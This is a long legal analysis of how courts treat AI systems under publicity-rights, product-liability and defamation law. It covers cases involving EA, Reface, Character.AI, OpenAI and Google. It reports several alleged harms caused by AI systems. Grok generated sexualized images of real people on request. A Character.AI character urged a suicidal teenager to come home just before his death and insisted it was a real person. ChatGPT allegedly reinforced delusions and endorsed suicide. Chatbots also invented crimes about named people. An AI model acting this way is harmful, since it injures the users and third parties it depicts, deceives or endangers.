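EA's programmers put great effort into the games, but much of it went into making the athletes accurate. Under the transformative-use test, the better a program is at copying a person, the weaker its maker's defense becomes. Dissenting judges in both cases thought the majorities had focused too narrowly on the avatars, and would have asked whether each game as a whole was a creative work. Their objection matters beyond games, because a realistic film biography also shows a famous person doing what made that person famous. California courts have protected such works more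 strongly. In 2018 an appeals court rejected Olivia de Havilland's suit over an actress's portrayal of her in the television drama *Feud*. In March 2026 another took an approach close to what the dissenters wanted for EA, and ruled for Netflix in a suit by a West Hollywood drag queen. *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* (Ball, Culp and Beldham) explains that the performer's likeness was a small part of a larger creative work, and that Netflix could also use it to market the work.

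In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2018), New York's highest court considered whether the person could be recognized, not what the artists had added. Lindsay Lohan said that the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and its advertising had copied her. One picture showed a blonde woman in a red bikini taking a selfie. The court accepted that an avatar could be a "portrait" under the state's 1903 privacy statute. But it dismissed the suit because it found only a generic, satirical picture of a young woman at the beach, whom nobody could reasonably identify as Lohan. Hart would have had a better chance under New York's test, since EA had copied details specific to him.

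### Swapping the face but keeping the body

The smartphone app Reface lets people put their own faces on celebrities in clips from films and television. The free version stamps the clips "made with reface app", and subscribers pay to remove the stamp. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the app's maker, NeoCortext, under section 3344. He argued that the stamped clips used his likeness to advertise the subscription.

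The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024), a ruling that does not bind later courts. NeoCortext argued that it had not knowingly used Young in particular. The judges disagreed because users could allegedly find him by searching the company's clip library by name, which was enough to suggest that the company knew. They also rejected the copyright defense that had defeated Debra Laws's claim, because Young was objecting to an advertisement for another product, not to the distribution of the show.

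The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could rule for Young on the transformative-use test because the clips showed him in the role he was known for. According to The Fashion Law, an online publication, the trial judge had compared the app with EA's avatars and with a greeting card that put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress. The comparison with the card is apt, though Reface does the reverse, removing the celebrity's face and keeping the body and setting. Goodwin had relied on similar clues to identify White, but Young's claim is easier because the clips contain footage of his actual body. The court did not consider NeoCortext's separate First Amendment defense because the company raised it too late for the appeal.

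### Who could bring back Peter Cushing?

The parties to an English case about the film *Rogue One* agreed that the likeness was Peter Cushing's but disagreed about who could object to its use. Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film, died in 1994. The makers of *Rogue One* brought the character back in 2016 by digitally altering the appearance of another actor, Guy Henry, with permission from Cushing's executors.

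In 1993, when Cushing was terminally ill, the film company Tyburn hired him for a television film. His contract let Tyburn complete his performance with computer-generated imagery if necessary. Cushing also promised that if the film fell through, he would not let anyone else recreate him on screen without Tyburn's consent. Tyburn never made the film. It later sued his executors for breaking the promise, and those claims settled. It also sued Lucasfilm and the production company Lunak for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly gained at the claimant's expense.

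Two lower judges let that claim continue because the law was unsettled. The Court of Appeal ended it in December 2025. In *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited*, Carr, Birss and Zacaroli (2025) held that the filmmakers had taken nothing from Tyburn. Any rights in Cushing's image belonged to his estate, and Tyburn had only a contractual power to block other people's films. The judges rejected Tyburn's argument that this power was "akin" to property.

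In the baseball-card case, Judge Frank turned a similar promise into a right that Haelan could enforce against a rival, but the English judges treated Cushing's promise as binding only on the people who made it. Tyburn has since asked the UK Supreme Court to hear an appeal, according to *Help us UK Supreme Court, you're our only hope (for digital replicas)*.

### Sexual deepfakes and the limits of publicity rights

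In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began complying with large numbers of requests to undress people in photographs. Users of the social network X could type "Remove her clothes" under someone's picture, and Grok would post the result in public, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. It is clear whom such a picture shows, because Grok started from the person's own photograph. But the right of publicity suits these victims badly, because their injury is closer to Abigail Roberson's humiliation than to the income a baseball player loses when someone uses his fame to sell a product.

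Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design* that victims of deepfakes had usually been able to sue only the individuals who made them, and that St. Clair tried a new route by calling Grok a defective product. The rulings so far have been procedural. Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) that a federal judge refused her immediate protection but ordered xAI to explain why he should not grant it later, and asked why the case should not move to Texas. In July he refused to delay the transfer while she challenged it in a higher court. xAI has meanwhile sued St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she broke X's terms of service by suing in New York.

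Four other people have brought a proposed class action in California. One says she posted a fully clothed photograph on January 2 and found Grok's altered version the next day. xAI wanted this case in Texas too, but the judge declined to pause or move it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He also let the plaintiffs keep their names out of public filings. One of his reasons, according to Internet Cases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, was that people who learned their names could use Grok to make more pictures of them. These plaintiffs have good reason to fear the public recognition that Vanna White had to prove in her case over the robot.

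In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's sexual deepfakes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*).

### A detective nobody asked for

Suppose a coffee company, without naming anyone, asks an image generator for "a weary detective in his fifties, in a rumpled raincoat, drinking coffee at dawn". The generator produces a realistic face that many viewers recognize as a living actor who played a detective on television for years, and the company puts the picture on a billboard in Los Angeles.

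If the face is close enough to his, the actor can claim it is his likeness under section 3344. A jury would probably decide whether it is, as in the *Cheers* robots case. If viewers recognize him only from the raincoat and the pose, he would have to rely on the common law and Goodwin's broad idea of identity. The company would then argue, as Alarcon did, that the picture evokes the detective and not the actor.

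Section 3344 also requires a knowing use, which is harder to prove when the ad doesn't name the actor. NeoCortext allegedly had a library that users could search for Young, but the coffee company may never have noticed the resemblance. That defense would weaken if the company left the billboard up after the actor complained. It might fail entirely under the common law, because a California appeals court held in a case brought by Clint Eastwood that mistake and inadvertence are no defense. Kozinski's example of an advertiser who accidentally reminds people in Reno of their news anchor was far-fetched in 1993, but an image generator could easily produce such a likeness. Defendants have more protection in voice cases. If the billboard were a radio commercial with an accidental sound-alike, the actor would have to prove deliberate imitation under Midler's rule.

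The actor's fame matters less to a claim over his face than to one over his voice. Berman and Dubow's *Right of Publicity* notes that section 3344 protects celebrities and unknown people alike, although an unknown person may struggle to prove a financial loss. It describes the case of Russell Christoff, a kindergarten teacher who won $15.6 million from a jury because Nestlé had used his photograph on coffee packages for six years. Appeal courts later overturned the award in a dispute over whether he had sued in time.

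The transformative-use test would probably not protect the company. The picture is realistic and shows the actor in his best-known kind of role, as EA's games did with Hart and Keller. Turning him into a worm would help, but less in an advertisement than in a comic book. A novelist who used the same picture as one of many illustrations in a detective story would have a much better defense.

In New York, the actor would have to show that people could reasonably identify him in the picture. A recognizable face would probably be enough, since an avatar can be a portrait under New York law. He could not rely on the raincoat alone, because New York does not recognize the common-law claim that White used.

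## Can a chatbot be a defective product?

Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, delusions and violence that they blame on conversations with the software. Many of the lawsuits rely on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that a chatbot app could be a product for some purposes. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot app was defective, and most later rulings in chatbot cases have concerned procedure.

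### A mushroom guide and a landing chart

Lawyers recognize three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that the others don't have, like the wheel that crumbled under Donald MacPherson's Buick. A design defect makes every item too dangerous, even when built exactly to plan. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning, with the jar of belladonna labeled as dandelion an extreme example. In most states, a plaintiff can win a manufacturing defect case without proving that anyone was careless. For design defects, many courts ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer alternative at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Chatbot plaintiffs mostly allege design and warning defects, because they object to how the company meant the software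 to work.

These rules apply only to products, and courts have long held that ideas and words are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court thought strict liability was designed for physical objects, and feared that authors would keep quiet if they had to pay for readers' injuries regardless of fault. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check that its books are accurate.

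The same court had treated an aeronautical chart differently. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed while approaching Las Vegas. The numbers on the landing chart were correct, but it showed the approach in two drawings that appeared to be at the same scale when they were not. The court accepted that the chart was a defective product. In *Winter*, the judges explained that a pilot uses a chart the way a hiker uses a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. This is a fine distinction, since the mushroom hunters had also used their book as a tool. The judges added in passing that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

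For decades, however, courts treated software as a service and handled complaints about it under the contracts that users accept, as McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. When plaintiffs blamed violence on video games, or a suicide on Dungeons & Dragons, judges reasoned much as they had about the mushroom guide. They treated the disc or the book as a product, but not the ideas in it. A chatbot resembles the guide because it supplies words, and it resembles the chart because a company has designed it to give a particular person an answer, which that person may act on.

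### A fourteen-year-old and a character from television

This account of the Florida case comes from the complaint, and its allegations have not been proved. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a chatbot called LaMDA. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left, founded Character Technologies, and launched Character A.I., an app in which people talk to invented characters. The characters said "Uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of twelve.

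Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what she would say if he could come home right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

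Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway let all of Garcia's claims proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed partly because the companies had directed their conduct at Sewell, not his mother.

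### Defects in the app and ideas in the app

Character argued that its app was a service. Florida law does not define "product", so Conway looked at earlier cases about apps. She relied on a Florida trial judge's ruling in a suit over a crash, where the plaintiff said Lyft's app had distracted the driver. That judge treated the app as a product because the plaintiff objected to how it worked, not to any idea it expressed.

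Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like humans. Conway held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This test works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its characters say to adults. It is harder to apply to human mannerisms, because making a character insist that it is real is a design choice that determines what the character says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That argument could cover almost anything, since a dangerous passage in a mushroom guide is also possible only because of how the publisher produces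 its books. The test would also have been difficult to apply at trial, because Garcia would have had to show that an age check or a less human manner would have saved her son, and the jury would have had to separate those features from the words he read.

The companies answered the negligence claim by arguing that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida courts impose that duty on those who have custody of a person, such as hospitals. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character had custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for treating control over the app as a substitute for custody. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks and released the app anyway, which Conway found sufficient.

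The companies' main defense was the First Amendment. Character argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that Character could assert those rights for its users, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for its young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Character had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike. Conway drew instead on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

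Conway's reasoning is open to question because, if the rights at stake belong to listeners, it is not obvious why they should depend on whether a human wrote the words. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (FIRE, 2025), but the court refused permission in July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield.

### Google as a supplier

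Google had not made or distributed the app. But in Florida, a component's supplier can be liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and that made the product defective. Conway thought it would not be enough if Character had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without the cloud computing and specialized chips Google provided. Conway was prepared to apply component-maker liability, which Cardozo had left open in *MacPherson*, to a language model and the computers that ran it.

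Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character, which would require that Google actually knew of Character's wrong and substantially helped commit it. Google's employees had written internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA, its unreleased model, and Conway thought a jury could infer from them that Google knew Character's app was defective. This was generous to Garcia, because a company can know the risks of its own model without knowing that somebody else's product is defective. On substantial help, Conway distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had given ISIS only the service it gave everyone, because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character's needs.

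The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested Garcia's allegations and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. *How a $6M Verdict Led to Meta's $18B Settlement* (Ramirez, 2026) treats the Garcia settlement as a sign of where chatbot litigation is going, but it fits at least as well with the companies wanting to avoid a trial about a child's death. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's might offer plaintiffs "false hope". Conway's order does not bind other judges, though many lawyers now cite it.

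### Infinite scroll

Conway's line between design and content came partly from lawsuits that accused social media companies of addicting children. In the fall of 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held in *Social Media Cases* that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature. She let product liability claims proceed over some features because she found those features comparable to tangible goods, not ideas.

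The first of Kuhl's cases to reach a jury was *K.G.M. v. Meta*, brought by a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial, according to Scientific American. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (*Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, Law360, 2026).

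The jury found negligence, including a failure to warn, although people often describe this as a product liability verdict. Kuhl had already ruled that the platforms were not products. A plaintiff whose product liability claim fails can therefore still win large damages, but she must prove negligence.

The companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, relying on Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kuhl refused on June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She had told the jurors to base their decision on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, not on the content K.G.M. had seen. OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial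 evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any content". KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet.

In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). The settlement raised the cost of this kind of lawsuit but decided none of the legal questions.

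Kuhl's instruction would be hard to give in a chatbot case. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts say, so jurors can at least try to ignore them. But a chatbot that flatters its users or encourages their delusions does so in words. If a judge told jurors to ignore the words, they would have little left to consider except age checks, usage limits and missing warnings.

### Three judges and a betting app

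Plaintiffs have tried the same arguments against sports-betting apps with less success. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, several gamblers sued in New York, three of whom said they had become addicted. Kim (2025) reports in *DraftKings Defeats NY Products Liability Suit Over Betting Ads* that one had developed suicidal thoughts. In December 2025 Judge Denise Cote dismissed the case for good. She accepted that their distress was "real and severe" but held that product liability law does not cover mental distress without physical injury.

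The gamblers also complained about advertisements for "No Sweat" bets and about hosts who urged losing customers to keep playing. Those claims failed because the gamblers had not identified any deception that caused their addiction, as Tushnet (2025) explains in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*.

In March 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia, Joseph Leeson, dismissed a similar suit on broader grounds. He ruled that DraftKings had no duty to protect compulsive gamblers, and that its app, loyalty program and promotions were not a single product. He wrote that the state legislature should decide whether sportsbooks must design their apps differently, according to the Times Observer's *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules* (2026). Pennsylvania courts had already held that casinos have no such duty, so he had a closer precedent than Conway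 did. A federal judge in Illinois, by contrast, had accepted that a betting app's interface could be a product. The judge then refused to let DraftKings appeal that point immediately in *Beyer v. DraftKings, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026).

Cote's ruling matters most to chatbot users who survive. Garcia would have met the ruling's requirement, since Sewell died. Someone who spends months in a delusion and loses a job or a marriage might not meet it. K.G.M. also sued over harm to her mental health and won, but she won on negligence and in a different state.

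### Twelve lawsuits in San Francisco

In February 2026 a California judge ordered twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent to a single judge in San Francisco for the stages before trial. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Five of the eight cases described in the request to combine the suits concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The youngest of the dead, Adam Raine, was sixteen, and the oldest was forty-eight. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, one of the usual tests for a design defect.

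The proceeding is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The title shows very little about whether courts will accept the plaintiffs' theory, although McWaters and Stubblefield take it as a sign that they are willing to. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, explains that the court found that the cases were complex and raised common questions. The court did not answer those questions, so OpenAI can still argue, as Character did in Florida, that its chatbot is a service.

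Even a ruling that lets the plaintiffs' claim proceed might not settle whether a chatbot is a product. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge proposed to let a product claim over Uber's app proceed simply because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product.

Judges have made a few decisions in other suits against OpenAI. One decision involves the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he killed before killing himself. A state court is considering whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal court is considering whether it contributed to his. OpenAI wanted the federal judge to wait for the state court, but he refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether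 OpenAI had done anything wrong.

The same month, a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her asked a San Francisco judge for protection. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued. The order was temporary, but she got it within days and did not have to show that ChatGPT was a product.

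### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT, among other things, when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation.

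At least two survivors have since sued. One survivor's complaint, *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), calls ChatGPT a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) disputes that description, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The judge does not appear to have ruled. His decision will probably clarify the limits of *Garcia* more than the San Francisco cases will, because the people who died in Joshi's case had never used the product.

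### Eight states sue over safety claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in its own courts in June, and in September a federal judge sent its case back to state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the eight October complaints, which the states prepared with the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

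The states have chosen an easier route than the families. Laws against deceptive business practices generally cover services as well as goods, so a state can win without persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a product. It can also focus on what OpenAI told customers, and may not have to prove that a conversation caused a particular death. Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive practices statute survived for a similar reason, since she had alleged that the characters told users they were real. The states' suits may bring large penalties and change how OpenAI behaves, but compensating the injured is not their main purpose.

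### Whose words are they?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies rely on it because their users write the posts. The plaintiffs in K.G.M.'s case avoided it by suing over design. A California judge took a similar view in February 2026 when she tentatively let the state's suit against TikTok proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

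Chatbot plaintiffs can argue that Section 230 does not apply because nobody else wrote the chatbot's answers. A company could respond that its model only recombines what users type and what other people wrote in its training data. But the statute does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and a chatbot usually composes sentences that no user supplied. The defense looks stronger when a chatbot merely repeats a web page. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230.

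The First Amendment is probably the better defense, but it is hard to combine with Section 230. The more a company describes the output as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided it, as Section 230 requires. Character avoided the problem by relying on its users' right to listen. It also cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

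Those cases differ from *Garcia* because Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and could not know who was listening. The chatbot in *Garcia* was answering Sewell, who had allegedly sent the chatbots numerous messages about suicide, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A court could hold that chatbot output is speech in general and still allow liability for encouraging a particular person to die, because the First Amendment does not protect every use of words. The argument is less convincing where a chatbot gives accurate information that anyone could find in a library. If Reason's account is right, the Florida State conversations are closer to the mushroom guide, except that nobody says the information was wrong.

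### Who must warn whom?

OpenAI's argument about duty is stronger in the shooting case than Character's was in *Garcia*, because courts do not usually require one person to protect a stranger from another person's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

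Joshi's request for a system that alerts someone resembles the duty in *Tarasoff*, but therapists have professional training and a limited number of patients, while ChatGPT has over a billion users. OpenAI also says the user never announced a plan. And a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991. Joshi would do better to rely on the rule Conway used, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. She could then argue that OpenAI should have made ChatGPT recognize a dangerous series of questions and stop answering. That duty would not require OpenAI to report anyone, and it is easier to reconcile with users' privacy.

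The companies also argue that somebody else's decision caused the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, an independent act that breaks the connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. They often treated deliberate crimes the same way. The usual reply is that an act does not break the connection if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone cannot defend itself by arguing that the patient chose to die.

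This reply suits the suicide cases best. If a user repeatedly tells a chatbot that he wants to die, his death is the foreseeable danger, and it matters little that he made the final decision. The plaintiffs must still prove that a safer chatbot would have made a difference, which may be difficult if the user was already ill or had other sources of encouragement. In the shooting case, Joshi must show that the questions themselves made violence foreseeable. A jury reading them together after the attack may find the pattern obvious, but OpenAI will say that the software received them one at a time, from a student asking about his own campus.

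## Who answers for what an AI system says or decides?

Some people who sue over AI systems claim that the software said false things about them, misled them on a company's behalf, or rejected their job applications. Instead of arguing that it is a defective product, they rely on defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement, and on the rules that hold a company responsible for those who act for it. Both bodies of law developed around people who knew things, made choices and could go to court themselves.

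### What a defamed person must prove

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling on false statements by Google's AI products, Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation. The plaintiff must show that the statement was defamatory, that the defendant published it to a third party, that it referred to the plaintiff, that the third party understood it was defamatory, and that the plaintiff suffered injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people usually have to prove only negligence.

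AI systems complicate several elements of defamation. A newspaper prints the same sentence for everyone, so courts presume that somebody read it. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and a person described in those answers may never find out what other users saw. If the company warns users that answers may be wrong, it can also argue that no sensible reader would take them as fact.

Fault is the hardest element to apply to AI systems. A plaintiff who sues an organization must show what the people responsible for the publication knew. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and editor, who read the article before it ran, but usually nobody at an AI company reads the false sentence before the user does. The law has no test for what the model itself "knew", and so far courts have looked instead at what people at the company knew.

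### A radio host in Georgia

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. His was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

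Judge Tracie Cason let the case proceed in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024). In May 2025, after discovery, she granted OpenAI summary judgment. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). She based this finding partly on ChatGPT's warnings. Walters had also failed to show that the journalist believed the summary.

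Walters also lost on fault. He argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it sometimes made things up. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. According to Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), she rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model invents. Goldman also thinks her ruling implies that a company can't have actual malice if it takes steps to reduce false answers.

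Cason's distinction between general and particular knowledge is a fair reading of newspaper law. An editor is not reckless about a particular article just because he or she knows that some articles contain mistakes. But an editor can check an article before printing it. If a company avoids a finding of actual malice because nobody there knew about a particular answer, it has little reason to look for false ones.

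### Twenty-two statements about an activist

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, gave Google much more warning than Walters gave OpenAI. In December 2023 he learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, began corresponding with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. He sent two more letters to Google's legal department in July and August 2025.

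He is suing over twenty-two statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated after those letters. They include claims that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. She called AI defamation "a new frontier" but found she could decide the motion on established precedents. Google had assumed for the motion that an AI's output could be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question. Delaware's standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is also unusually low, and Starbuck had to show only that he could possibly win, not that he probably would.

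That standard helped Starbuck most on publication. His best evidence that other people had seen the falsehoods was a statement from Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to accept this output as true while treating the AI's output about him as false. Adams replied that the software might track its users and might have counted correctly. But a chatbot can produce a precise number without consulting any records, so Starbuck will probably need Google's logs to prove the count. He also described two people who had asked him about the accusations in person, but his lawyer admitted that proving their accounts could be difficult.

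The software had also "admitted" that Google deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics the company's executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery.

The letters are stronger evidence because they could show that people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams answered that managing an AI product is a team effort and that the legal department might include people responsible for the product's output. But she had not seen the letters, and assumed in Starbuck's favor that they might have identified the same twenty-two statements.

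If they did not, Starbuck has a harder argument to make. Someone who knows that a chatbot has invented a link between him and a white supremacist does not know that it will later invent a shooting, but may know that it keeps inventing crimes about him. That is more specific than what OpenAI knew, which was that a model sometimes makes mistakes. Neither judge decided whether this more specific knowledge is enough for actual malice. It probably should be if the company had a practical way to stop the inventions, such as blocking answers about him, and chose not to use it. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring him to do so this early in the case.

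The two rulings do not conflict. Cason had evidence about the warnings the journalist saw, including expert testimony that Walters did not rebut, while Adams had only a complaint that mentioned no warnings. Walters, too, had survived a motion to dismiss, sixteen months before he lost. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, ended without a ruling that would help him here.

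### A solar company and two German publishers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may be able to prove harm, which Walters could not. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

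The company sued Google in March 2025, claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024 alone. It says customers will testify that they believed the false statement and acted on it. If the court treats the company as a private business, it will need to prove only that Google was negligent, meaning that Google failed to take reasonable care in building, testing or correcting the system. The company could then win without showing that anyone at Google knew about the statement.

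So far the parties have mostly disputed which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court because Google had moved it too late. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that Google had already learned from a letter demanding the damages that it could ask for a federal court. No judge appears to have ruled since then on whether Google defamed the company.

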